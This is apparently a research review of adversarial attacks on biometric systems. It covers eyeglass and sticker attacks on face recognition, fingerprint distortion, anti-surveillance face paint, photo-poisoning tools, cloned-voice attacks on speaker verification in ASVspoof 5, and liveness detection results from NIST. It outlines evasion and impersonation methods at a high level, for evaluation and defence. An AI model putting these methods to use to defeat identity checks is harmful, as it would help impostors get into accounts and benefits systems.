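| Network | Wearer | Evasion | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
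| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Evasion worked for every attacker. Success at impersonation depended on the pairing of attacker and target, and the threshold widened the differences. With it, two of the six pairings still succeeded every time and two dropped to zero. The average success rate across all six, 68% without the threshold and 54% with it, does not describe any single pairing well.

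The training photographs may have made wearer C harder to disguise from the smaller network. C was the only person who wore glasses in them, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with C. Frames of the standard size never stopped the network from recognizing C, and the 80% figure comes from a larger pair that covered about 10% of the image.

The thresholds were also lenient. On the 143-person network, the chosen threshold gave a false-match rate of 0.4% without an attack, 40 times the limit in NIST's current identity guidelines. When the researchers raised the threshold until no false matches remained, the network accepted only 41.42% of genuine photographs. The network was too weak to run at the strictness a bank would need today, so the experiment cannot show how the glasses would have performed at that level.

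Sharif and colleagues also attacked a commercial face-recognition service without knowing how it worked. They enrolled ten people and tried four impersonations, running each three times. All succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the impersonation. The service returned its three best guesses with a confidence score for each, and the researchers used these to guide their search. They tested the resulting glasses only in image files, not on people in front of a camera.

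In another test on image files, they tried to stop an older face detector from finding a face. This worked on 19 of 20 photographs, but the average pixel change was about 16 steps, nine times the average for the perturbations that fooled the recognition networks. In some pictures the change was obvious.

### Ten people with stickers

Zheng and colleagues chose a much harder target, a version of ArcFace that learned from millions of photographs, compared embeddings and scored 99.77% on a standard accuracy test. They cite a 2020 study in which the eyeglass method failed against matchers of this kind. Their own method used a printed sticker on the forehead. They analysed 5,880 photographs of ten volunteers, taken under three levels of light and with four expressions. They moved the camera on a rail so that every volunteer went through the same small changes of angle, at most five degrees to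 either side and two degrees up or down.

With a neutral expression and normal light, the sticker lowered the volunteers' average similarity to their own records from 0.92 to 0.31. The team then paired each volunteer with another as the victim, and across these ten pairs the sticker raised the average similarity to the victim from 0.09 to 0.30. Results for individual pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.46. Impersonation was clearly harder than evasion when measured by the change in score, which was 0.21 for impersonation and 0.61 for evasion.

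Zheng and colleagues left out success rates so that their comparison would not depend on a threshold. A matcher's operator still needs to know whether the scores would have crossed one. Deb and colleagues give two thresholds for ArcFace at a false match rate of 0.1%: 0.28 in their main tests and 0.36 in their illustrations. The two thresholds give very different results when applied to the average score of each volunteer or pair in the sticker study.

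| Threshold | Volunteers no longer matching themselves | Pairs matching the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 0.36 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

These counts are only a rough guide, because both thresholds come from other photographs and possibly from a different version of the network. But a difference of 0.08 in the threshold changes which attack looks more dangerous. In this study, a threshold of 0.28 was much closer to the strangers' starting score of 0.09 against their victims than to 0.92, where evasion started. NIST's stricter limit would favour evasion further.

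Zheng and colleagues had full knowledge of the network they attacked. On three other networks, the same stickers raised the average similarity to the victim from 0.30 to 0.38, from 0.17 to 0.29 and from 0.06 to 0.16. These gains of roughly 0.1 are about half the gain on the known network. Zheng and colleagues describe the attack's performance as far from satisfactory, even though they did not try to make the sticker inconspicuous.

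### Matchers the attacker has never seen

How well a perturbation transfers to an unfamiliar matcher depends on the substitute model the attacker used to make it. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) ranks transfer between networks of the same design as easier than transfer between different designs. Similarly, in tests on five face-recognition systems with the *FACESEC* framework, knowing the target's architecture helped a black-box attacker much more than knowing its training data. A service that keeps its training photographs secret but uses a published architecture may therefore be revealing the information that is more useful to an attacker.

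The largest black-box test on faces covered here is by Deb and colleagues. They trained a generator network to produce perturbations that fooled FaceNet, then tested them on four matchers not used in the training. Two were commercial products, one among the top performers in NIST's tests. The table compares the generator with an older method, also using FaceNet, that alters every pixel in repeated steps. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the attack succeeded at a false match rate of 0.1%.

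| Matcher | Evasion, older method | Evasion, AdvBiom | Impersonation, AdvBiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (known to the attacker) | 99.70% | 99.67% | 20.85% |
| SphereFace | 99.34% | 97.22% | 20.19% |
| ArcFace | 33.25% | 64.53% | 24.30% |
| Commercial matcher 1 | 18.74% | 82.98% | 20.75% |
| Commercial matcher 2 | 1.49% | 60.71% | 19.85% |

In white-box tests on FaceNet, the two methods were equally good at evasion, but on the second commercial matcher the generator succeeded 40 times as often as the older method. Deb and colleagues attribute this to the generator's focus on the parts of the face that most matchers rely on, while the older method changes every pixel, including many that matter only to FaceNet. In impersonation, the older method had a higher success rate than the generator on FaceNet, 76.79% against 20.85%, but reached only 1.76% and 12.49% on the commercial products. Fitting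 a perturbation closely to one network seems to reduce its ability to fool others.

The 20% impersonation rate is lower than the evasion figures, but strangers would match only 0.1% of the time at that threshold. The perturbation therefore made a false match about 200 times as likely.

The evasion results come from 484,514 comparisons between altered and enrolled photographs of 1,680 people. The sample is far larger than in any test with live wearers, and the use of commercial matchers makes the results more relevant to real services. But the altered images never passed through a camera, so the evasion rates are only a rough upper limit on what the same perturbations could achieve on a real face.

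Deb and colleagues suggest that evasion could also be used against other people. An intruder who got into a national identity system's database could alter the enrolled photographs so that the rightful owners no longer matched them. The researchers' example is India's Aadhaar, which controls access to government benefits and handled 1.3 billion authentication requests in September 2022.

### From faces to fingerprints

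Most fingerprint matchers compare minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. They record the position and direction of each one and check whether two prints have enough of them in the same arrangement. Small changes in brightness leave that arrangement intact, so a perturbation designed for photographs has little effect.

For fingerprints, Deb and colleagues therefore built a different kind of attack, which moves the minutiae slightly and then bends the whole print as skin might stretch. It needs no access to any matcher. They tested it on two commercial products and DeepPrint, a neural-network research matcher, using three collections of prints. The table gives the share of genuine pairs each system accepted before and after the attack, at a false match rate of 0.01%, which is also NIST's limit.

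| Matcher | 2,000 pairs | 27,000 pairs | 1,369 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher 3 | 99.05% → 56.25% | 99.42% → 37.67% | 94.89% → 22.31% |
| Commercial matcher 4 | 97.00% → 41.35% | 98.24% → 25.69% | 94.15% → 5.52% |
| DeepPrint | 94.55% → 46.35% | 96.52% → 69.42% | 75.36% → 20.62% |

Pixel-level attacks did much less damage to the commercial products. On the set of 2,000 pairs, both products still accepted at least 92.65% of genuine pairs under four such attacks, while DeepPrint accepted only 30.40% to 68.75%. Deb and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepPrint's reliance on the texture of the print. They also computed the perturbations using full knowledge of DeepPrint, so part of the difference may be that the attacks transferred poorly to other matchers.

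This attack achieves evasion, but nothing in the result suggests that it would let someone pass as another person. For one commercial matcher, the average score of genuine pairs dropped from 183.87 to 55.55, close to the threshold of 48, while the average score of pairs from different fingers changed by only 0.53.

It is also doubtful that the altered print counts as an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense, in which a person would still read the input correctly. Deb and colleagues used an automatic score, which averaged 0.86 out of 1, to check that the altered images still looked like fingerprints, but they did not check whether a human examiner would still attribute them to the same finger. Examiners also compare minutiae, so moving these changes the evidence that identifies the finger, and an examiner might reject the altered print much as the matcher does.

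Deb and colleagues used only digital images, as in their face tests. A person pressing a finger on a sensor cannot alter the finger's ridges the way a program alters pixels, so the figures apply mainly to injected or stored images. They also do not carry over to iris matchers, which compare other features and were not tested.

### Face paint in public places

People who evade face recognition for privacy, for example at a lawful protest, cannot control who photographs them. Sharif and colleagues mentioned this use in 2016. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed simple painted patterns for it that need not be tailored to each wearer. They note that other recent physical attacks need special equipment, such as a projector or a 3D printer, or a separate calculation for each user.

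The researchers optimised the paint patterns on digital photographs, then estimated their effect on more realistic pictures in which an image generator had drawn the paint onto faces. Finally, they painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs from five angles and two distances. Ten face-recognition networks compared the photographs, using thresholds the researchers had set with unpainted pictures from the same day. The figures are averages over the ten networks.

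| Pattern | Correct recognition, generated images | Correct recognition, painted faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Optimised, limited colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Optimised, any colours | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The simulation ranked the patterns correctly but greatly overestimated how well the best one worked. On real faces, that pattern made the networks miss about one genuine match in five. Random paint accounted for roughly a quarter of the loss, so optimisation contributed, but far less than it had on the generated images.

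Results for individual networks varied widely around the average. Recognition fell to 55.3% and 48.7% on two versions of FaceNet, a design from 2015, but five of the ten networks still recognised more than 90% of the painted faces. Those five included all three that use transformers, a newer type of network. Borsukiewicz and colleagues did not run a controlled test of any commercial service.

Several participants did report that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint. The researchers attribute this to the strict thresholds that phones probably use, but the reports are anecdotes. The main experiment favoured the matchers because the light was even, the pictures were sharp, and no time passed between the photographs being compared. A street camera searching a database of millions of older photographs might do worse, but the researchers did not test this.

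Someone avoiding surveillance also has to succeed in every photograph, whereas an impostor has to succeed only once within the permitted number of attempts. If each picture independently had a 19.8% chance of failing to match, the chance of three failing in a row would be 0.198³, or about 0.8%. Failures are not independent, though, because a pattern that fools a network in one picture will probably fool it in the next. The person would still need to know which network the cameras use, and usually has no way to find out.

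Borsukiewicz and colleagues present their method only as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, and acknowledge that covering the face would give simpler and stronger anonymity in most situations. They use the same point to answer concerns about criminal misuse, since criminals have easier ways to hide. The paint is also obvious to people nearby and may attract the attention the wearer hoped to avoid.

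### Altering photographs before sharing them

Another group of privacy tools alters photographs that people post online. If a company copies these pictures into a database, the aim is that an ordinary photograph of the person taken later will not match them. Researchers class this as poisoning because the altered images enter the system's own data.

The newest tools hide the perturbation inside an edit that the user wants anyway. In *Flux-Guard*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that applies a requested change, such as new make-up or glasses, while pushing the face towards a chosen other identity. They optimised each picture against three networks and tested it on a fourth. On two collections of photographs, the edited faces matched the chosen identity in 86.5% and 75.6% of cases on average, at a nominal false match rate of 1%.

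That threshold is 100 times more lenient than NIST's limit, and in practice it allowed more false matches than its nominal rate. Unedited photographs in the first collection matched the chosen identity 10.4% of the time on average, and 23.1% of the time on one network. A stricter threshold would reduce both this baseline and the attack's success rate, but the published figures don't show by how much.

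In a second test, closer to what a user cares about, the researchers searched for each edited face in a gallery that contained another photograph of its owner. The chosen person came first in 58.5% of searches, although the owner's record could still have appeared further down the list. For two commercial services, the team reported only the average confidence that the edited face showed the chosen person, so the services might also have matched the owner. The lack of a camera test matters less here than in the other studies, because a shared picture stays digital and the edits kept more of their effect after compression and blurring than those of rival methods.

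Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, object to the whole approach because a picture's owner can never change the perturbation in a copy someone else has made, while the company holding that copy can switch to a better network at any time. The perturbation must therefore fool every network that anyone develops for as long as the person's face remains recognisable.

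One study tested Fawkes, which has been downloaded more than 500,000 times, and a similar tool called LowKey on over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, the study altered all the stored pictures of a different celebrity, and a face recognition network then tried to identify that person from unaltered ones. A standard network misidentified the protected celebrities 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else.

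The first version of Fawkes had almost no effect on any network other than the one its makers had targeted. The second, from April 2021, fooled several established networks but not MagFace, which had appeared the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a face-recognition model that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model released in the same month as LowKey. Face-recognition companies could therefore defeat the protection just by updating their software, without knowing that users had altered their pictures.

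A company that knew about these tools could act sooner. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the public tools on other people's photographs and trained a network to give the altered and original versions similar embeddings. The network then made no more errors on protected users than on others. A separate detector caught 99.8% of altered pictures with 99.8% precision, which suggests that using such a tool could draw attention to someone.

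Updating Fawkes did not restore a user's privacy. When half of a person's pictures carried the old perturbation and half the new one, the face recognition error rate was only 6%, even on the network that the new version alone defeated every time. A single unaltered photograph online also removed much of the protection. Most adults already have such photographs online, and a company could choose to rely on pictures from before these tools existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people who want protection from face recognition should look to legislation.

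The experiments used tidy collections of celebrity photographs and protected one user at a time, which may have made the company's task easier than it would be in reality. They also gave the users some advantages, such as protecting every picture and counting only the network's first guess. The argument about timing does not depend on those details, and it also applies to Flux-Guard, which was tested only on existing networks.

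Radiya-Dixit and colleagues distinguish this from evasion at the moment of capture, as with paint or glasses, where they think the evader has the advantage because the operator must commit to a matcher first and the evader can then adapt to it. This holds for a gate or a live watchlist, where a missed match lets the person through. But an operator who keeps the footage can search it again years later with a better matcher, so a painted face in an archive has the same weakness as an altered photograph online.

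## What happens when voice verification is attacked on a large scale?

Banks and call centres use a caller's voice to confirm identity, and software can now copy a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. ASVspoof 5, an academic competition held in 2024, tested defences against more than half a million fake recordings. The best systems caught most of them, but only at thresholds that the organisers chose using the correct answers. The same systems made several times as many errors on recordings from other collections.

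### Two checks on one voice

A well-protected voice check has two parts. A speaker verifier compares the caller's embedding with the account holder's, as a face matcher does, and a spoof detector classifies the recording as genuine or fake human speech.

Voice verification needs both parts for the same reason that a face check needs both a matcher and spoof detection. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) measured how much fakes mislead a standard verifier. Its equal error rate was 5.22% when it had to tell account holders from strangers, and 32.11% when it had to tell account holders from fakes of their voices.

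The system has to combine the verifier's and the detector's results into one decision. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) explains how. Each part first expresses its result as a log-likelihood ratio. The verifier's ratio is the logarithm of how many times more likely the recording would be if it came from the account holder than if it came from a stranger. The detector's ratio compares the account holder with a fake instead. Positive numbers favour the caller.

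Suppose a cloned voice gets 6 from the verifier and −4 from the detector. The average is 1, so a system that averages the two and accepts anything above 0 lets the clone in. A better rule, which Kurnaz and colleagues take from earlier work, is

s = −log[(1 − ρ)e⁻ᵃ + ρe⁻ᵇ],

where a is the verifier's ratio, b is the detector's, and ρ is the share of impostors that the operator expects to be fakes rather than strangers. With ρ at 0.5, the clone scores about −3.3 and the system rejects it, because a very good voice match can no longer cancel strong evidence of a fake. In Kurnaz and colleagues' experiments, non-linear rules consistently did better than linear ones. Some systems skip this step and train one network to do both jobs, but it is then harder to tell which job went wrong when the system makes a mistake.

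### Half a million fakes from volunteers' recordings

Earlier editions of the competition relied mainly on studio recordings of about 100 people. For ASVspoof 5, the organisers used audiobooks that volunteers had recorded at home on their own equipment, which gave them almost 2,000 speakers. Specialists from several research groups then produced fakes with 32 methods. The organisers put eight methods in the training data, eight others in the development data and another 16 in the evaluation data, so every team's system was tested on attacks that were new to it.

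The first track tested spoof detection alone, on 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes. The second tested the voice verifier and spoof detector together, on a subset of the same recordings.

The organisers also tried to remove accidental clues that a recording was fake. Some speech synthesisers always set the loudest point of a recording to the same level, or leave unusual silences at the start and end. A detector that learned these patterns would do well in the laboratory but fail against an attacker who trimmed the silence. The organisers therefore cut the silences at random points and set the loudest point to the same level in every development and evaluation recording, genuine or fake. They left the training data unchanged to encourage teams to find more reliable clues.

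Many evaluation recordings were also compressed in the ways that phone networks and music files compress audio. Compression alone raised the standard verifier's equal error rate against ordinary strangers from 2.20% to 6.00%.

In the second track's scenario, the attacker feeds fake speech straight into a phone line, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. The results therefore apply to injection attacks and are much weaker evidence about recordings played aloud into a handset. The competition also left out people who disguise their voices to avoid matching their own records.

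### What the two filters aim at

Nine of the 16 evaluation attacks are ordinary fakes, made by synthesising speech from text or converting one person's speech into another's voice. The other seven add an adversarial filter to a recording that is already fake. One filter, Malafide, aims to evade the spoof detector by making it classify the fake as genuine. The other, Malacopula, aims to induce a false match by making the verifier match the fake more closely to the account holder. Three attacks use Malafide, three use Malacopula and one uses both.

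Wang and colleagues ran the attacks against the standard verifier and against a spoof detector that had done well in earlier competitions. The table gives equal error rates (50% is chance level) before and after filtering for the five filtered attacks whose unfiltered versions were also in the evaluation data.

| Fake speech | Filter | Verifier's error | Spoof detector's error |
|---|---|---|---|
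| Synthesiser 1 | Malafide | 44.64% → 34.28% | 16.44% → 50.02% |
| Synthesiser 1 | Both | 44.64% → 41.12% | 16.44% → 42.85% |
| Synthesiser 2 | Malacopula | 27.52% → 37.14% | 17.63% → 27.48% |
| Voice converter 1 | Malacopula | 15.77% → 34.68% | 31.35% → 27.60% |
| Voice converter 2 | Malacopula | 9.96% → 29.30% | 21.01% → 19.50% |

Each filter worked against the system it was designed to attack. Malafide reduced the detector to guessing, but it also made the speech a weaker match for the account holder's voice, and the verifier's error fell by about ten percentage points. Malacopula raised the verifier's error every time and made the detector clearly worse in only one case out of three.

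The organisers had tuned Malacopula on a different verifier from the one they tested, so its effect transferred. The evidence that Malafide transfers is weaker, because they tuned it on a detector of the same design as the one in the table. A second detector did even worse, going from 22.58% to 57.64%, but it shares part of its design with the first.

The filters also make speech sound worse, because the organisers tuned them only to mislead machines. Scores from a program that estimates the naturalness of speech could separate genuine recordings from Malacopula-filtered fakes with an equal error rate between 0.80% and 5.31%. Wang and colleagues suggest adding such scores to spoof detectors. The scores would not be enough alone, since the same program rated unfiltered speech from one synthesiser as slightly more natural than real speech, with an equal error rate of 55.96%.

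### An old synthesiser that fooled almost everything

MaryTTS speech fooled the standard verifier more often than any other attack, with an equal error rate of 49.80%. The synthesiser uses much older technology, cutting recordings of the target person into short pieces and joining them to form new sentences, without a filter or neural network. The two spoof detectors had equal error rates of 63.75% and 59.99% on this speech, so they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than real speech.

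Detectors probably miss MaryTTS because it joins pieces of the account holder's real voice, while detectors trained on neural synthesisers look for traces that MaryTTS does not leave. Wang and colleagues could hear the joins in casual listening, and the naturalness program separated MaryTTS from genuine speech fairly well, with an error rate of 13.05%. Similar synthesisers have caused trouble since the first ASVspoof competition in 2015, so a defender who tests only against the latest voice-cloning software may miss a simpler attack.

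### How the organisers counted errors

Earlier competitions ranked spoof detectors by equal error rate, which treats both mistakes as equally important. ASVspoof 5 used a detection cost instead:

cost = 1.90 × miss rate + false-acceptance rate.

A miss here is a genuine recording that the system rejects, and a false acceptance is a fake that it accepts. A system that misses 5% of genuine recordings and accepts 10% of fakes has a cost of 1.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.195.

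*ASVspoof 5*, the competition overview by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), bases the 1.90 on the assumptions that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake does ten times as much harm as rejecting a genuine caller. Out of 1,000 calls, 950 are then genuine and 50 are fake. A 5% miss rate turns away 47.5 genuine callers on average, and a 10% false-acceptance rate lets in five fakes. If each rejected genuine caller counts as 1 unit of harm and each accepted fake as 10, the total is 97.5 units, which is 0.195 of the 500 units that would result from accepting every call.

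An operator would therefore get a cost of 1.0 by switching the detector off. An operator who expected fewer attacks, or lost more money to each one, would need a different multiplier and might rank the competing systems differently.

The second track's cost has three parts, because a complete voice check can also accept a stranger:

cost = 1.58 × share of account holders rejected + 0.16 × share of strangers accepted + 0.84 × share of fakes accepted.

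Strangers count for little because the organisers assumed that fewer than one call in 100 would come from an impostor using their own voice.

### The results

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) analyses 53 teams' competition entries. The organisers ran each track under two conditions. In the restricted condition, teams could train their spoof detectors only on the competition's own data. In the open condition, they could also start from large speech models that other groups had trained on huge collections of recordings.

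| Measure | Restricted | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Best spoof detector, cost | 0.2436 | 0.0750 |
| Best spoof detector, equal error rate | 8.61% | 2.59% |
| Best complete voice check, cost | 0.2814 | 0.0756 |

The best complete voice checks had costs of about 0.28 and 0.08. The organisers' verifier, which had no spoof detector, scored 0.69, so most of the gain came from detecting fakes. Most of the leading teams also put more effort into spoof detection, and the winning entry combined 12 spoof detectors with a single verifier.

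The best open entry's cost of 0.0756 means that it accepted at most 9% of fakes, and fewer if it made any other mistakes. For the best restricted entry, the limit is about 33%. These limits are averages over all 16 attacks, and an attacker would choose the one that worked best. Running 12 detectors on every call may also be impractical. Kurnaz and colleagues later trained one detector and one verifier to work together and scored 0.196 on the same data.

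Large pretrained models helped most where the restricted systems were weakest. Among the better half of the entries, the gap between adversarial and ordinary attacks shrank greatly in the open condition, although the filtered fakes were still generally harder to detect. MaryTTS, the hardest attack in the restricted condition, became one of the easiest. The hardest was now YourTTS, an off-the-shelf voice-cloning program, with a cost of 0.33 in the detection track. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on an enormous amount of natural speech is better at detecting anything unnatural, whereas a small detector mainly learns the faults of the fakes in its training set.

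*Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a single network that both verifies speakers and detects spoofed speech. Its scores for six of the seven filtered attacks, and for MaryTTS, still overlap with its scores for real people.

Encodec, which compresses audio with a neural network, caused a separate difficulty because it rebuilds speech much as a synthesiser does and so leaves similar traces on genuine recordings. In the restricted condition, the detection cost on Encodec recordings was 0.35 for the best detector and 0.55 for the second best. With pretrained models, the three best detectors had costs below 0.2. If phone and messaging services adopt such compression widely, these traces will no longer show that a voice is fake.

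### Good separation, bad threshold

All these costs assume the ideal threshold for each system, which the organisers could find only because they knew which recordings were fake. A bank has to fix its threshold before the calls arrive, so the organisers also calculated each detector's cost at a threshold set in advance. Some of the best entries failed completely at that threshold.

The winning open spoof detector had a detection cost of 0.0750 at the ideal threshold and 1.0 at the preset one. The preset threshold was −log(1.90), or about −0.64, the correct cutoff for log-likelihood ratios under the organisers' assumptions. But the winning system's scores were between 0 and 1, all above that threshold, so it accepted every recording, genuine or fake. Two more of the top five did the same. The third-placed system had properly converted its scores to log-likelihood ratios, and its cost rose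 only from 0.0937 to 0.1375.

This failure is easy to repair. If y is a score between 0 and 1 that behaves like a probability, log(y/(1 − y)) puts it on the right scale. A score of 0.9 becomes 2.20, above the threshold, and 0.2 becomes −1.39, below it. In 2026, Wang and colleagues applied this conversion to the winning system and found a dramatic improvement. The organisers had encouraged teams to submit converted scores but had not required it, so the failure is due as much to the competition's rules as to the quality of the detectors.

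Setting a detector's threshold is much harder when the recordings it will face differ from those used to choose it. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a detector trained on an earlier ASVspoof collection, where its equal error rate was 0.21%. They kept the threshold from that collection and ran the detector on real and fake clips of celebrities and politicians from the internet. It accepted only 0.3% of the fakes but rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech. At the ideal threshold for the new clips, both error rates would have been 11.2%. The detection cost under the ASVspoof 5 formula was about 1.50 instead of 0.32, which is worse than having no detector.

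Zhou and Wang then tried seven ways to correct the detector using recordings without their true labels. They proved that any correction that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the equal error rate unchanged, though it can still improve the threshold. The most successful method treated the highest-scoring quarter of the clips as genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake, then placed the threshold between them. It cut the average of the two error rates on the internet clips from 39.5% to 24.4%.

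The same method made the detector accept every recording in another collection, where 96% were fake. Both quarters consisted mostly of fakes, so the threshold was set wrong. An operator therefore needs some labelled recordings of its own callers, or at least a realistic estimate of how common attacks are. The study tested only one detector, and others may degrade less when conditions change.

### Speech generators newer than the competition

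ASVspoof 5 dates from 2024, and voice generators have improved since. The competition's own detectors also made more errors outside its data. Wang and colleagues asked the teams behind the five best open detectors to run them on five other collections, and four agreed. On ASVspoof 5 recordings, the four had equal error rates between 3.30% and 4.33%. On the other collections, the rates ranged from 6.85% to 26.63%, and 19 of the 20 results were above 10%. Those collections were older than ASVspoof 5, so the increase shows how closely the detectors had fitted their training data, not the effect of newer generators.

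Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight existing detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech from ten generators, eight of them released in 2025. The best detector, trained on ASVspoof 5 data, had an equal error rate of 28.98%. Another detector trained on the same data did no better than chance, at 51.53%, and four of the eight had rates of 47% or more. On one of the voice converters, every detector had a rate of at least 41%.

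Ordinary processing also affected detection. Saving the fakes as MP3 files raised the best detector's error from 26.7% to 48.4%, while adding background noise lowered it to about 18%. Noise would probably help less on real calls, because Sharma and Wang processed only the fakes and a detector could have picked them out by the noise itself. They also cut every clip to four seconds, which gives a detector less audio than most phone calls would.

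Other tests from 2026 had similar results. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* reports an equal error rate of 0.83% on fakes from familiar generators and a rate about 30 times as high on eight newer ones. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* compares four types of detector on three recent generators and finds none reliable against all three. It also reports near-perfect results for a proprietary detector, but three generators are too few to show how well that detector would work on others.

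Detectors that miss fakes from a new speech generator may catch them after retraining. *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026) examines fakes from a tuned version of the speech generator F5-TTS, which existing detectors were worse at catching. After the researchers retrained a detector on the tuned version's output, it caught both those fakes and fakes from the original version. The retraining required samples from the new generator, which a bank may not get until someone has used it in an attack.

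## Do liveness checks stop altered faces?

Liveness checks catch most photographs, screens and masks, at least when developers know what kinds of attack to expect. They may not stop people who wear a perturbation on their face, because a living person is in front of the camera. Few experiments have tested whether an attack can pass several checks at once. The most striking so far, a 2026 study of an optical illusion, is weaker evidence than it appears from its headline figures.

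### What spoof detectors look for

Some liveness checks look for signs that the camera is pointed at a photograph or screen, such as paper texture, distorted colours, glare and the rippled moiré patterns of a display. *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (Khan, 2026) describes other detectors that look for blinking and lip movement, measure depth, use infrared to tell materials apart, or detect the pulse from tiny colour changes in the skin. Active checks ask the user to blink or turn their head, for example.

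A live person wearing a printed pattern, like the eyeglass frames and forehead stickers in earlier experiments, gives a detector much less to find.

| Signal | Photograph or screen | Live person wearing a printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Paper, ripples or glare across the face | Ordinary skin outside the pattern |
| Depth | Flat | Normal face shape |
| Motion | None, or a recording | Natural |
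| Pulse | Usually missing or distorted | Present in uncovered skin |
| Response to a prompt | Hard to produce | The person does as asked |

A liveness detector learns whatever separates the genuine faces from the attacks in its training data. If every attack in that data is a photograph, screen or mask, the detector isn't trained to treat a small altered patch on a real face as an attack, even when nobody has tampered with the data.

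In *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image*, Raha and Chae (2025) deliberately trained a detector to use the surroundings of the face, because live users appear against a normal background and attacks appear against paper or a screen. Its average error was 2.7% on a collection of 60 people. They did not test anyone wearing an adversarial pattern, but such a person would have a normal background, like a live user.

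A detector that checks only whether a living person is present is right to classify someone wearing a sticker as "live". Presentation attack detection is broader. Under the international standard, an attack is anything shown to the sensor "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy", which includes the sticker. Developers could train detectors on worn patterns, but genuine users also wear glasses, make-up and plasters, and a detector that rejected everything unusual would turn many of them away.

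Detectors can also struggle with familiar attacks when the recording conditions change. When trained and tested on the same collection, Khan's detector made no errors on two collections of photo and replay attacks, and its average error was 3.11% on a collection with 14 attack types. Raha and Chae cite a 2018 detector by Yaojie Liu and colleagues that estimated depth and pulse and had average errors of 27.6% and 28.4% on collections it had not trained on.

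### Attacks accepted and genuine users rejected

The testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, also defines two error rates for the spoof detector itself. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks. Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of attack, because a detector may handle one type well and another badly.

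Suppose a tester tries a detector on 1,000 genuine users, 900 photographs and 100 live people with altered faces, at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Genuine users rejected | Photographs accepted | Altered faces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 9 of 900 (1%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Strict | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 0 of 900 (0%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |

At the lenient threshold, the detector accepts 69 of the 1,000 attacks, or 6.9%. Competitions often rank detectors by the mean of the two error rates, which here is (6.9% + 1%) / 2 = 3.95%. This mean is low even though the detector accepts three in five altered faces. The strict threshold stops nearly all altered faces but rejects one genuine user in four.

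An attack that gets past the detector still has to produce the right answer from the face matcher.

### NIST's evaluation

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. The results date from September 2023 and appear to be NIST's latest on spoof detection, since NIST does not list it among the face tests open to repeat submissions.

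For each attack type, the table gives the share of attacks that the best algorithm accepted when it rejected 1% of genuine users. Impersonation and evasion were separate detection tasks.

| Attack | Impersonation task | Evasion task |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
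| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |

NIST named only the attacks that several developers detected well, so readers cannot tell whether any undisclosed type involves a live person wearing an adversarial pattern. All the attacks are publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. The protective mask result shows that software can learn to detect an obvious covering worn on a face.

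Both type 4 results come from the same 619 images. Only 27 algorithms attempted the evasion task, which could explain part of the gap, but the algorithm that accepted 13% of these images when looking for impersonation accepted 63% when looking for evasion. Ngan and colleagues think such differences suggest that developers aim the two functions at different kinds of attack. In either task, even with the best algorithm, an operator would have had to reject about one genuine user in five to accept only 1% of type 4 attacks.

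Detectors also did worse when the edges of the photograph or tablet, and the hands holding it, were out of view. In the evasion task, the tenth-best algorithm accepted 51% of these attacks when the edges were visible and 83% when they were not. Some detectors evidently rely on the frame around the fake face, much as Raha and Chae's does by design, and an altered live face has no such frame.

Ngan and colleagues combined four of the more accurate algorithms by adding their scores, and the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack and most types of evasion attack. Biometric Update concluded in *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* that the best software should give businesses confidence that they are catching most spoof attempts. This is fair for photographs and silicone masks, but buyers can't assume that their product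 performs as well as the best one. In the impersonation task, the tenth-best algorithm accepted 47% of type 1 attacks and 59% of type 4 attacks.

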